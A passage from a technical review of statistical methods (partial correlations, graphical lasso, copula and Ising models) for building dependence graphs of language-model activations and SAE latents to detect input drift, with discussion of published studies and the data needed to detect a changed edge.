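Conversely, two units can have a nonzero partial correlation even though they are conditionally independent. Suppose that unit 2 is standard normal, and that units 1 and 3 each equal the square of unit 2 plus their own independent noise with variance 2. Given unit 2, units 1 and 3 are independent. But a standard normal variable is uncorrelated with its own square, so a linear regression on unit 2 explains none of their variance, and their partial correlation equals their ordinary correlation, 0.5.

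A partial correlation is also a single number, but the true conditional correlation between two units may depend on the values of the other units, as *Elliptical graphical modelling* (2015) points out. For example, two units might rise together on prompts about code and move in opposite directions on prose, and the precision matrix would combine both relationships into one number.

A drift alarm can still detect shift when activations are not Gaussian, because if a true partial correlation differs between the reference and test windows, the distribution has changed, whatever its shape. However, the operator can't rely on Gaussian formulas to judge how large a difference could arise by chance, and should be careful about explaining the alarm in terms of which units interact.

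### How activations depart from the bell curve

ReLU, a common nonlinearity, replaces every negative value with zero. If we apply it to the original chain of three units, the correlation of neighbours drops from 0.8 to 0.75, and the partial correlation of units 1 and 3 rises from 0 to 0.03. This new edge is real, because when unit 2 is logged as zero, we can't tell how far below zero it was before ReLU, and unit 1 still carries some information about unit 3. ReLU weakens negative correlations much more than positive ones. For example, a correlation of −0.8 becomes −0.43.

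Language models produce massive activations, which are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size within a layer, according to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025). Earlier work summarised in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that a hidden representation typically has fewer than ten of them. They appear as early as the first layer and shrink in the last few. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also finds them in image generators, and notes that in language models they often occur in fixed dimensions of tokens that carry little information.

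A few tokens with extreme activations can dominate a covariance matrix. Suppose two units are independent with variance 1, except that on one token in a thousand both have the value 1,000. If the monitor pools all tokens, their correlation is 0.999. If texts then become shorter, so that these tokens make up one in 200, the covariance rises from about 1,000 to about 5,000. The monitor would signal a large shift even though only the length of the texts had changed.

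Recording a single token position mostly avoids this, because massive activations can be nearly constant across inputs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the hidden state of the affected token keeps nearly the same length and direction across inputs and tasks. A constant unit has zero covariance with every other unit, but a unit with a value of 1,000 that fluctuates by 1% has a standard deviation of 10, so the analyst should still scale each unit before comparing covariance matrices. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that one input channel controls whether a token develops massive activations. If so, the affected units should become massive together, and a graph that treats them as separate nodes will mostly show the effect of that one channel.

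Tails can also be heavy in a milder way, for example if all activations are larger on some inputs than on others. Rossell and Zwiernik study this case through elliptical distributions, whose surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids, like a Gaussian's. One example is the multivariate t-distribution, whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom decrease. With $k$ degrees of freedom, the squares of two uncorrelated units still have a correlation of $1/(k-1)$, or 0.25 for $k = 5$. No two units in a non-Gaussian elliptical distribution are exactly conditionally independent, so the true dependence graph has every possible edge even if the precision matrix has many zeros.

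This problem is smaller than it sounds. Rossell and Zwiernik prove that within this family, if two units have zero partial correlation, no function of one is correlated with the other given the remaining units. A zero partial correlation therefore still rules out relations like the one between speed and wingspan. When the operator monitors thousands of units, they can also tell from the other units how large the activations are on this input. With 5 degrees of freedom, conditioning on 4,094 other units reduces the correlation between the squares from 0.25 to about 0.0002.

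Noise in the estimated correlations is a bigger problem. With 5 degrees of freedom, an estimated correlation varies by chance about 1.7 times as much as it would for Gaussian data, so a Gaussian test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would flag about 26% of uncorrelated pairs.

### Normalisation and determinism

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean across units from each token's activations, so before the learned rescaling the activations sum to zero and each can be computed exactly from the others. Their covariance matrix therefore has no inverse, however many inputs the window contains.

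Dropping one unit makes the matrix invertible, but the result can be very misleading. Suppose 4,096 units are independent with equal variances before we subtract their average. Afterwards, every pair has a harmless correlation of −0.0002. But if we drop one unit and invert the matrix, every remaining pair has a partial correlation of −0.5, because the other 4,093 units determine the sum of the pair and the dropped unit. The graphical lasso would avoid the problem, since covariances this small are far below any practical penalty.

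Many recent models use RMS normalisation, which fixes the sum of the squared activations but doesn't subtract their average. The covariance matrix can then be invertible, and even diagonal. But if we know all the activations except two, the squares of those two must add up to a known number, so every pair is conditionally dependent. Recording the residual stream before normalisation avoids both this constraint and the one created by subtracting the average.

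Combining several layers in one monitor creates a related difficulty. In a Gaussian graphical model, each unit equals a linear prediction from the others plus random noise. A network with fixed weights has no such noise, because its later activations are functions of earlier ones. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) use sparse linear regressions to connect units across layers and interpret the residuals as the error of a linear approximation.

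That error depends on the data. Suppose a unit applies ReLU to an input with mean 0 and variance 1. Regressing the unit on this input gives a slope of 0.5. If the input's mean rises to 1, the slope rises to 0.84. A graph of regression coefficients would then show a stronger link, even though the network is the same and only the mean has shifted.

Exact copies can also make the graph miss dependence. Suppose unit 2 in one layer has the same value as unit 1 in the layer before, and unit 3 depends on that value. Given either unit 1 or unit 2, the other adds no information about unit 3, so the graph has no edge from unit 3 to either of them, although it depends on both. Near-copies are probably common in the residual stream, since each layer only adds to what is already there. Estimating a separate graph for each layer therefore seems safer.

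### Two latents that rarely fire

SAE latents are zero on most tokens, which makes correlations between them hard to interpret. Suppose two latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens. If they were independent, they would fire together on 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 of tokens. If they never fire together, the covariance between their on/off variables is 0 − 0.000001. Each variable has a variance of 0.001 × 0.999, so the correlation is about −0.001, close to the zero expected if they were independent. The table shows other cases.

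| How the latents relate | Joint firings per million tokens | Correlation | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fire together | 0 | −0.001 | −∞ |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Together ten times as often as by chance | 10 | 0.009 | 2.3 |
| Together half the time | 500 | 0.50 | 7.6 |
| Always fire together | 1,000 | 1 | +∞ |

(The log odds ratio measures how much the odds of one latent firing rise when the other fires.)

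Perfect mutual exclusion is therefore very hard to detect from correlations. This matters because SAEs may well produce a lot of it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study concepts that vary along a range, such as temperature or the day of the week. An SAE can represent such a concept with many latents, each responding to one part of the range, so latents for different parts tend not to fire together.

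The log odds ratio shows exclusion clearly, but it can't make it easier to detect, because the data contain so little evidence. Rejecting independence at the 5% level would require about 3 million tokens with no joint firings. A Bonferroni correction for the 134 million pairs in a small SAE raises that to about 22 million. The real requirement is higher, because successive tokens are not independent observations.

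Drift in the other direction is much easier to detect. If two latents that never fired together start to do so on a tenth of their firings, a million-token window will contain about 100 joint firings instead of none.

### How a TopK rule creates dependence

Some SAEs use a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. If exactly $k$ latents are active for every token, the number of active latents has no variance. Give each latent an indicator that is 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise. The covariances of any one indicator with all the others must then add up to minus its own variance, even if the network's features are unrelated.

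If 16,384 equally active latents share this negative dependence evenly, each pair has a correlation of −1/16,383, or about −0.00006. The dependence is stronger if a few latents compete for the same places. With ten latents, five places and each latent on for half of the tokens, every pair has a correlation of −0.11. Conditional dependence is more extreme, because if we know the state of all but two latents and one place is left, exactly one of those two is on.

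For drift detection, this means that a change in some latents can change others. If new prompts strongly activate 20 latents, up to 20 others become inactive, even though their own features haven't changed. An SAE that gives each latent its own fixed threshold doesn't have this problem.

### Transforming each unit with a copula

One remedy is to transform each unit to be Gaussian and then estimate the graph as before. Liu, Lafferty and Wasserman (2009), in *The Nonparanormal*, assume that there is an increasing function $f_j$ for each unit such that $f_1(x_1), \dots, f_p(x_p)$ are jointly Gaussian. The dependence between the units is then a Gaussian copula, which is what remains of a joint Gaussian distribution when we ignore the marginal distributions. If the functions are also differentiable, two units are conditionally independent exactly when their entry in the precision matrix of the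 transformed units is zero.

The estimator has four steps:

1. For each activation, compute the share of the window in which the unit is no higher.
2. Clip very small and very large shares. For 1,000 inputs, the limits are about 1% and 99%.
3. Convert each share to the value with the same rank in a standard normal distribution.
4. Compute the covariance matrix of the results and run the graphical lasso on it.

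The method handles outliers well because clipping would reduce a massive activation of 1,000 to about 2.3. But with clipping, halving the error bound that Liu and colleagues prove takes roughly 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for Gaussian data.

Estimators based on Kendall's τ avoid this problem. For two units, τ is the average score over all pairs of inputs. A pair scores +1 if both units have higher activations on the same input, −1 if they have higher activations on different inputs, and 0 if either unit has a tie. If the units are continuous and have a Gaussian copula, the correlation between their activations, after each is transformed to be Gaussian, is $\sin(\pi\tau/2)$.

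The copula assumption still excludes many kinds of dependence. An increasing function can straighten a curved relation, but not one that changes direction, like the relation between speed and wingspan.

It also fails if a unit has many exact zeros, since no increasing function can turn many identical values into a bell curve. *A Comparison of Zero-Inflated Models for Modern Biomedical Data* (2024) calls Gaussian copulas "not valid for zero-inflated variables". For example, suppose two latents are identical and fire on 0.1% of tokens. In 99.8% of pairs of tokens, both latents are tied at zero, so τ is only 0.002. The formula for continuous units then gives a correlation of 0.003 instead of 1.

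### Treating zeros as hidden values

The truncated Gaussian copula deals with the zeros by assuming that each is a hidden value that fell below a threshold. Yoon, Carroll and Gaynanova (2018), in *Sparse semiparametric canonical correlation analysis for data of mixed types*, introduced it for biological measurements with many zeros. The model is

$$x_j = \begin{cases} u_j & \text{if } u_j > c_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

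where the hidden variables $u_1, \dots, u_p$ have a Gaussian copula. Yoon and colleagues first compute Kendall's τ for each pair of units and estimate each threshold from the unit's share of zeros. They then use a bridge function, which gives the expected τ for any hidden correlation and pair of thresholds, and find the correlation that matches the observed τ. Finally, they adjust the matrix so that it has an inverse. Up to a constant factor, the error shrinks as fast as for ordinary correlations of Gaussian data. *Phylogenetically informed Bayesian truncated copula graphical models for microbial association networks* (2021) uses the same model to estimate a sparse dependence graph among microbes, many of which are absent from many samples.

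This looks like a natural model of ReLU, with the hidden variable being the value just before the nonlinearity. But in a whole SAE, these values are linear functions of a hidden vector with perhaps a few thousand coordinates. If the SAE has 16,384 latents, the true correlation matrix of these values has no inverse, so the graph among the hidden variables isn't defined. The model could still work for a subset with fewer latents than the hidden vector has coordinates. TopK also breaks the assumption of a fixed threshold, because the cut-off for a latent depends on how strong the other latents are on that token.

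The proof of the error bound also assumes bounded thresholds. A latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens has a threshold of 3.1 standard deviations, and the constant in the bound grows quickly as thresholds rise. If two such latents are independent, they fire together about once in a million tokens, and in 37% of million-token windows they never do. In those windows, every hidden correlation between about −0.3 and −1 fits the data almost equally well, so the estimate is close to meaningless.

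### Using only on and off

Another approach is to ignore the size of activations and record only whether each unit is on (1) or off (0). The Ising model describes such data with pairwise interactions. In the form that Loh and Wainwright (2012), in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, use, the probability of a pattern $x$ is

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\sum_{s<t} \theta_{st}\, x_s x_t + \sum_s \theta_s x_s\Big)$$

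Here $\theta_s$ affects how often unit $s$ is on, and $\theta_{st}$ is the strength of the edge between units $s$ and $t$, or zero if they have no edge. With only two units, $\theta_{st}$ is the log odds ratio from the table. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it requires summing over all $2^p$ patterns, which is infeasible for more than a few dozen units unless the graph has a special structure.

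Logistic regression gets around this. Given the other units, the probability that unit $s$ is on is

$$P(x_s = 1 \mid \text{rest}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\theta_s - \sum_{t} \theta_{st}\, x_t\big)}$$

which doesn't involve $Z$. The analyst fits one such regression for each unit, with a penalty on the absolute size of the edge coefficients, as in the nodewise lasso. Each pair of units then has two estimates. De Canditiis (2019), in *A global approach for learning sparse Ising models*, describes rules that keep the smaller or the larger of the two, and proposes fitting all the regressions together so that each pair has only one coefficient.

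The theory for the separate regressions requires that a version of irrepresentability holds, that neighbours are not too redundant, and that edges exceed a minimum strength. De Canditiis considers similar conditions for the joint fit impossible to verify in practice. Her model also omits the terms $\theta_s$ and codes the states as +1 and −1, which implies that every unit is on half the time. That would be badly wrong for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, for which $\theta_s$ is about −6.9 when states are coded as 0 and 1.

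The penalty can also remove real edges between rare latents. In the 0/1 version, an isolated pair gets an edge only if its covariance exceeds the penalty, and for two latents that fire on 0.1% of tokens, the covariance is at most 0.001. Theory suggests a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\log p / n}$, which is 0.003 for 16,384 latents and a million tokens. With that penalty, even two identical latents this rare would get no edge. Dividing each predictor by its standard deviation solves this problem by raising the maximum to 0.032.

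Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model to on/off SAE codes to find groups of related latents, so the approach is feasible. Its main drawback is that a latent can double in strength without changing the graph. The model also leaves out interactions among three or more latents, and it gives every pattern a positive probability, whereas a TopK rule makes most patterns impossible.

### When the inverse covariance still shows the graph

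Loh and Wainwright show that whether the graphical lasso is suitable for on/off data depends on the shape of the graph. They computed the exact inverse covariance matrix for small Ising models with equal edge strengths. For a chain of four units, the zeros in the inverse matched the missing edges exactly, as they would for a Gaussian. For a ring of four units, the inverse had no zeros, although the two pairs of opposite units have no edge between them.

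In general, they prove that the zeros are right for trees and for graphs in which fully connected groups meet only at single units. In other graphs, the zero for a pair of units is still correct if removing some single unit would separate them. The graphical lasso, followed by removal of small entries, then recovers sufficiently strong edges from a number of observations proportional to $d^2 \log p$, where $d$ is the largest number of neighbours. This again requires a form of irrepresentability. For other graphs, the method is generally inconsistent, meaning it can give the wrong edges however much data there is.

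The error may be small in practice. For the ring, the exact probabilities give a partial correlation of 0.10 between neighbours and 0.003 between opposite units. An analyst would need several hundred thousand inputs to tell 0.003 from zero, so the false edges would rarely appear with a typical window.

Loh and Wainwright also give an exact repair, which is to add the product of two opposite units to the list of variables. This produces the correct zero for the other opposite pair, but the analyst has to know the graph to choose the right products. If no unit has more than $d$ neighbours, regressing each unit on all products of up to $d$ other units finds its neighbours in any graph. With 16,384 latents and $d = 3$, there are more than 700 billion products. Loh and Wainwright suggest first screening for units that correlate noticeably with the one being regressed, which works if dependence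 fades quickly with distance in the graph.

### Keeping the sizes as well

Score matching is an option for continuous units that don't fit a Gaussian copula. Lin, Zhang and Michailidis (2025), in *Covariate-dependent Graphical Model Estimation via Neural Networks with Statistical Guarantees*, review work that measures the dependence of units $j$ and $k$ by

$$\Omega_{jk} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 \log p(x)}{\partial x_j\, \partial x_k}\right)^2\right]$$

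where $p(x)$ is the joint density of the units. For Gaussian data, $\Omega_{jk}$ is the squared entry of the precision matrix. More generally, for a smooth density that is positive everywhere, it is zero exactly when the two units are conditionally independent, so it would show a relation like the one between speed and wingspan.

One method estimates it by training a neural network to output the gradient of $\log p(x)$, with a penalty that favours zeros in $\Omega$. Taking the gradient removes the need to compute the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. But the method needs a density with continuous derivatives. Residual-stream coordinates may have one, at least before normalisation, but a ReLU unit or an SAE latent doesn't, because it is exactly zero with positive probability.

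Hurdle models are designed for such data. They describe separately whether each unit is on and how large its activation is when it is on. In a graphical version, two units can be linked through their on/off states, through their sizes, or through the state of one and the size of the other. The pair has no edge only if all of these links are absent. A hurdle model allows the inputs that switch a latent on to differ from those that make it strong because, unlike the truncated copula, it doesn't assume that a zero is a small value that was cut off to zero.

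This approach needs up to four parameters per pair of latents instead of one, and there may be too little data to estimate them. The relationship between two latents' activation sizes can only be estimated from tokens on which both fire. If two independent latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens, a million tokens will include about one on which both fire.

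## What have dependence graphs of real activations shown?

A few researchers have fitted conditional-dependence graphs to the activations of real language models, to interpret the models rather than monitor them. Their results still give some idea of how many edges such a graph has and how much it changes from one sample to the next.

### A lasso graph of Gemma's latents

In a preliminary 2026 experiment, a researcher applied the nodewise lasso, which regresses each unit on the others, to SAE latents from layer 10 of Google's Gemma 2 27B. The SAE has about 131,000 latents. The text came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. About 134 latents were active on an average token, so the average latent was active on roughly 0.1% of tokens.

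The pipeline has six steps:

1. Run random text sequences through the model and record the latents.
2. Compute the correlation of every pair of latents and discard the pairs that fail a significance test. For each latent, keep only the top few candidates.
3. Regress each latent on its candidates with the lasso, after tuning the penalty for that latent.
4. Draw an edge between two latents only if each has a nonzero coefficient in the other's regression.
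5. Repeat all this on 30 random samples. For each sample, also run the pipeline on a shuffled copy, in which every latent's values are in a random order of their own.
6. Keep the edges that recur in more samples than the shuffled copies can account for.

The significance test in step 2 converts each correlation $r$ to a Fisher z-score, $z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$. For Gaussian data, its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ regardless of the true correlation. The researcher then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted pairs to a tolerated level $q$. The procedure sorts the p-values of all $m$ pairs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $kq/m$, and accepts the $k$ pairs with the smallest p-values.

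This is much less strict than a Bonferroni correction. The latents form about 8.6 billion pairs, so Bonferroni at 5% would require a p-value below about 6 × 10⁻¹². With $q$ = 10%, if a million pairs pass, the cut-off is about 10⁻⁵. The p-values may be unreliable for latents that are nearly always zero, so the shuffled copies are a useful second check.

| Edge appears in at least | Edges found | Expected by chance | Estimated share of false edges |
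|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 runs | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 runs | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 10 runs | 5,286 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 runs | 302 | 0 | 0% |

The researcher kept the 57,047 edges that appeared at least twice, which is about one pair in 150,000.

The graph also varies widely between runs on the same data source. Judging from the full set of counts, an average run had between about 12,000 and 16,000 edges, and two runs shared only about 13% to 24% of them. An operator who estimated such a graph last week and again today would therefore see most edges change, even if the traffic had not. Larger samples would probably help, since this experiment used only 200 activation samples per latent.

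Shuffling removes every relation between latents, so comparing real samples with shuffled ones can show that two latents are related, but not that they stay related once the others are known. If two latents are connected only through a third, and the screening step drops the third from their candidate lists, the lasso may join the two directly. The pipeline would keep this false edge because it would recur in the real samples and be missing from the shuffled ones.

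The researcher looked more closely at the 302 edges that appeared in every run. These edges connect 227 latents, less than 0.2% of the total. One connected group contains 98 of these latents, and many tiny groups seem to consist of near-duplicates whose directions in the SAE almost coincide. A few small groups have a clear theme, usually grammatical. One has nine latents for possessive pronouns, another has nine for forms of "to be" with some description, and a third has seven for "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb. The communities inside the large group have less clear themes, and some mix technical jargon, legal language and code.

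Edge strength was only weakly related to the similarity of the latents' directions, so the graph contains information that the SAE's weights alone do not. But grammar words occur in nearly all English text, so the most stable edges may be among the least useful for detecting a change of topic, although a change of language would surely affect them.

The researcher warns that this is not a true precision graph, because the latents are not Gaussian, and that "stable" only means stable under resampling of one dataset. The graph also depends on the correlations from the screening step. That step would almost certainly discard a pair of rare latents that never fire together, because their correlation is very close to zero.

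### Ising couplings among latents

Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model to on/off SAE latents to look for patterns such as mutual exclusion. They rejected Gaussian graphical models because the latents are clearly not Gaussian.

The edge strengths in the Ising model are called couplings, and their signs show how the SAE divides up a concept. For example, the activations for the days of the week form a circle in Llama 3.1 8B. If seven latents each respond to a different day, they exclude one another and their couplings are negative. If a small group of latents describes the whole circle together, all of them fire on every day and their couplings are positive. The SAEs that the team trained on Llama 3.1 8B were in between, with many overlapping latents for each concept and a mixture of signs.

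Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with a known answer. They defined 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of points from four of the shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on two million such data points and then tried to work out which latents belonged to which shape:

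1. Fit the couplings by maximising the pseudo-likelihood, the product of each latent's probability given all the others.
2. Choose the penalty with the extended BIC, with $\gamma = 0.5$.
3. Ignore the signs of the couplings and divide the latents into groups with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with unusually strong links inside them.
4. Run a principal component analysis on each group. If the variance drops sharply after the first few components, the group probably describes a low-dimensional shape.

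The groups matched the true shapes most clearly when the SAE kept about 8 to 16 latents active per data point. With fewer active latents, the same latents represented several shapes and the groups were less distinct. With more, a single shape split into several groups.

The team then applied the method to an SAE with 32,768 latents at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. It recovered separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which they had already located with labelled prompts. It also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. The evidence for this group rests more on interpretation because they had no labelled prompts for it.

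Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the Ising model was needed by comparing five similarity measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and the conditional co-activation probability separated the three concepts best. The Pearson correlation of activation sizes and the similarity of the latents' directions failed to separate them.

Conditional co-activation is the probability that one latent fires when another does. It needs only counts for pairs and doesn't adjust for the other latents. The comparison therefore gives good reason to use on/off patterns, but only weak reason to estimate conditional dependence. Nine latents are also too few to settle the matter.

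Bhalla and colleagues themselves call this kind of recovery unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things. They also found that different SAEs trained on the same layer learn quite different latents, even when the SAEs preserve the same overall geometry. A monitor would need to use the same SAE for the reference and test windows, because replacing it would substantially change the graph.

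### Regressions from one layer to the next

Yin and colleagues also use the lasso, but their method, CircuitLasso, regresses each unit only on units from earlier in the network. For SAE latents at two layers, it finds the matrix $A$ that minimises

$$\lVert Z_{\text{later}} - A^\top Z_{\text{earlier}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

where each $Z$ holds the values of one layer's latents over many inputs. A nonzero entry in $A$ becomes an arrow from the earlier latent to the later one. The direction comes from the order in which the network computes things, and the data play no part in choosing it.

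CircuitLasso gives a different graph from the nodewise lasso, even with perfect estimates. Suppose units 1 and 2 are independent, and unit 3 in the next layer is their sum plus noise, where unit 1, unit 2 and the noise each have variance 1. CircuitLasso would draw arrows from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3. A dependence graph would have these two edges plus one between units 1 and 2, with a partial correlation of −0.5, because for a given value of unit 3, a high value of unit 1 makes a high value of unit 2 less likely.

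Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with methods that intervene on the network, using InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to have known circuits. Over 17 tasks, CircuitLasso's circuits differed from the true ones by 3.16 edges on average, against 2.98 for the best intervention method, and it took 16 seconds against 49. About four-fifths of its errors were missing edges. These are good results, but the benchmark measures whether a method finds the network's computation, and a graph can do badly on that test and still accurately describe how activations vary together.

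When Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 small on about 8,500 example sentences from linguistics publications, it connected a latent for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". They regard this edge as a mistake and think the two ideas often occur together in those sentences. Someone studying the network's mechanism would want to remove the edge, but it might be worth keeping in a drift monitor, because an edge that comes from the data is likely to change when the data do.

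Latents in adjacent layers can also be near-copies of each other. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, measured correlations between latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. They found latents for panic in six successive layers, each with a correlation of at least 0.96 with its counterpart in the next layer. If a lasso regression includes several such near-copies, small differences between samples may decide which one gets an edge in the graph. The graph could then change between windows because of sampling noise alone.

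Balcells and colleagues used only pairwise measures, such as the correlation between two latents and the share of firings they have in common. These measures barely changed when the amount of text from the same dataset increased from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The correlation between two latents only weakly predicted how much switching off the first would change the second.

### Functional networks

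Several other studies borrow the term "functional network" from neuroscience, where it means a set of brain regions whose activity varies together. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Network*, built functional networks for small image classifiers with 400 to 1,500 hidden neurons. They considered partial correlation but chose ordinary correlation because partial correlation is hard to estimate for many neurons. They probably could have estimated it for networks this small, since each dataset had at least 50,000 training images, but the difficulty certainly applies to a language model.

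Their graph starts with the strongest set of links that connects all the neurons without a loop. They then add the next-strongest links, ignoring signs, until the graph reaches a chosen density. They used these graphs to compare training methods and found, for example, that networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, had graphs with more loops and shorter paths.

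A fixed density is a serious drawback for monitoring, because a shift that halved every correlation would leave the ranking of the links, and so the graph, unchanged. Zhang and colleagues do suggest that differences between the graphs for different datasets could help explain differences in performance, which is close to the idea of a drift monitor.

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for groups of neurons instead of edges. The team used independent component analysis (ICA), which treats the activations as a weighted sum of hidden signals that are as independent of each other as possible. The neurons with large weights for one signal form one network. The team extracted 10 template networks from a set of texts, then analysed further texts one at a time and counted the networks that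 resembled each template. The table shows some of the counts for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Template | News | Wikipedia | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 64 | 73 | 55 | 58 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| 10 | 64 | 70 | 55 | 2 |

Template 7 recurs in all four kinds of text, but template 8 appears only in code. A monitor based on these networks would probably raise an alarm when users started sending more code, even if the model handled code well.

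The criterion for a match was lenient. Two networks counted as similar if the neurons they shared made up more than 20% of the distinct neurons in the two combined, so two networks of 30 neurons needed to share only 11. Even so, ChatGLM3-6B produced only 19 matches across all templates and datasets. Liu and colleagues think that functions are more finely divided in larger models, and that 10 components from a short text can't capture this. Whatever the cause, a monitor can't use a structure that doesn't reappear on new text of the same kind.

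Liu and colleagues also showed that GPT-2's performance depends on the networks. Switching off the neurons in 10 networks, less than 2% of the total, cut its accuracy at classifying news from 86% to 56%. Switching off a random 15% cut it only to 85%. But the experiment doesn't show that the grouping itself is important, because ICA may tend to select neurons with unusually large activations, and the random neurons were not matched for activation size.

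*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, uses functional networks to tell whether one model derives from another. The method gives two models the same texts and compares how the average activity of each network rises and falls over the tokens. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the best-matching pair of networks had a rank correlation of 0.95. This is the largest of 4,096 values, so it shows that at least one network survived fine-tuning but provides little evidence about the others. The test also varies the model and keeps the inputs fixed, whereas a drift monitor has to detect changes in the inputs to a fixed model.

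### Harmless changes and harmful ones

A dependence graph is useful for detecting harmful shift only if it stays much the same on harmless data and changes on data the model can't handle. The counts from Qwen suggest that the first condition may be hard to meet.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) give another reason for concern in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. They told five language models which links were present in a three-node network, then changed only the instruction, asking either whether a two-step path existed or whether there was a direct link. To measure influence, they shifted the output of one attention head up and down by two standard deviations and recorded the response in later parts of the model. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on a later head more than doubled when the question changed from the path to the direct link, while its influence on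 another fell almost to zero.

These effects come from interventions, and a graph estimated from ordinary activations may not change in the same way. But if the relations between components depend on the task, a change in what users ask for could look much like drift.

No published study appears to have tested both conditions on a conditional-dependence graph of activations. The Gemma study lists the effect of different datasets as a question for later work, and the other graph studies were not designed to detect shift. One could run the test without much difficulty by measuring, with samples of equal size, how many edges two graphs share when both come from the same dataset, when they come from different harmless datasets such as news and code, and when one comes from data on which the model's accuracy is known to fall. The graph would be promising if the overlap were clearly lowest in the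 last case. Running a plain covariance test on the same samples would show whether the graph was worth the extra computation.

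## How is a change in a dependence graph detected?

The obvious method is to fit one sparse graph to the reference window and another to the test window, then list the edges that only one of them has. This list can be badly wrong, because each graph has its own random errors and the penalty that makes the graphs sparse also distorts them.

### Why subtracting two graphs misleads

In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulation, the nodewise lasso found 1,109 of 1,747 true edges. If it had the same chance of finding each edge, a second sample from the same distribution would give a graph of about the same size, but the two graphs would disagree on about 810 edges. An operator comparing them would count these disagreements as changes even though the distribution was the same. The lasso graphs of Gemma's latents varied even more, since two runs on the same data source shared at most a quarter of their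 edges.

Strong correlations between units make this worse. In *Proximity-Based Anomaly Detection using Sparse Structure Learning* (2009), Idé, Lozano and colleagues fitted graphs to the exchange rates of 12 currencies over windows of 100 days, then added noise with a standard deviation one tenth of the data's and fitted the graphs again. When about half of the possible edges were absent, the nodewise lasso flipped about a quarter of all possible edges. The graphical lasso was much more stable. Several European currencies moved almost together, and the nodewise lasso selected among them nearly at random, as it might among near-copies of a latent.

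The penalty can produce a false change even when the covariance matrices are known exactly. Suppose that both links in the three-unit chain weaken, so the correlation of neighbours falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and that of units 1 and 3 from 0.64 to 0.36. Units 1 and 3 have no true edge before or after. As before, a graphical lasso with a penalty of 0.3 gives the reference graph a false edge between them. In the test window, the penalty shrinks the correlation of neighbours to 0.3, so the two links account for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the correlation between units 1 and 3. The remaining 0.27 is below the penalty, so the false edge disappears. Subtracting the graphs therefore shows a lost edge between units 1 and 3, which never had one, and does not show that the two real links weakened.

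### How much data does one changed edge need?

An analyst can compare the partial correlations themselves, rather than lists of edges, and test whether they differ between windows by more than chance would explain. Suppose each window in the main example has 200 independent observations. The correlation between units 1 and 3 rises from 0.64 to 0.8, and their partial correlation given unit 2 rises from 0 to 0.44.

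The Fisher z-score, which the Gemma study used for ordinary correlations, also works for partial ones. For Gaussian data, its standard error is then about $1/\sqrt{n-k-3}$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ is the number of units we condition on. Here $k$ is 1, so the standard error is 0.071 in each window and 0.101 for the difference between windows. A partial correlation of 0.44 has a z-score of 0.478, and the expected test statistic is

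$$\frac{0.478 - 0}{0.101} \approx 4.7$$

If the operator had planned to test only this pair, the threshold at the 5% level would be 1.96, and the test would detect the change more than 99% of the time.

With 4,096 units and no particular pair in mind, the operator has 8,386,560 pairs to test. The Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to about 5.8, and the same test would now miss the change about 86% of the time. With about 300 observations per window, the expected statistic reaches the threshold and the chance of detection is about 50%. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 450 observations per window.

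These figures assume that the operator knows to condition on unit 2 alone. If the test conditions on all 4,094 other units, a 50% chance of detection takes about 4,400 observations per window. Comparing the ordinary correlations of units 1 and 3, without conditioning on anything, would take about 590. Conditioning on unit 2 alone halves that number, while conditioning on every other unit multiplies it by more than seven. A sparse graph can suggest which few units to condition on, but the test then has to allow for errors in that choice. The test would also need more observations if they were successive tokens from one text, because those are not independent.

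### Estimating the change directly

If most edges stay the same, it makes sense to build that assumption into the estimate. The joint graphical lasso, by Danaher and co-authors, fits both precision matrices together and penalises the difference between them. With $\ell$ for the Gaussian log-likelihood of each window, it maximises

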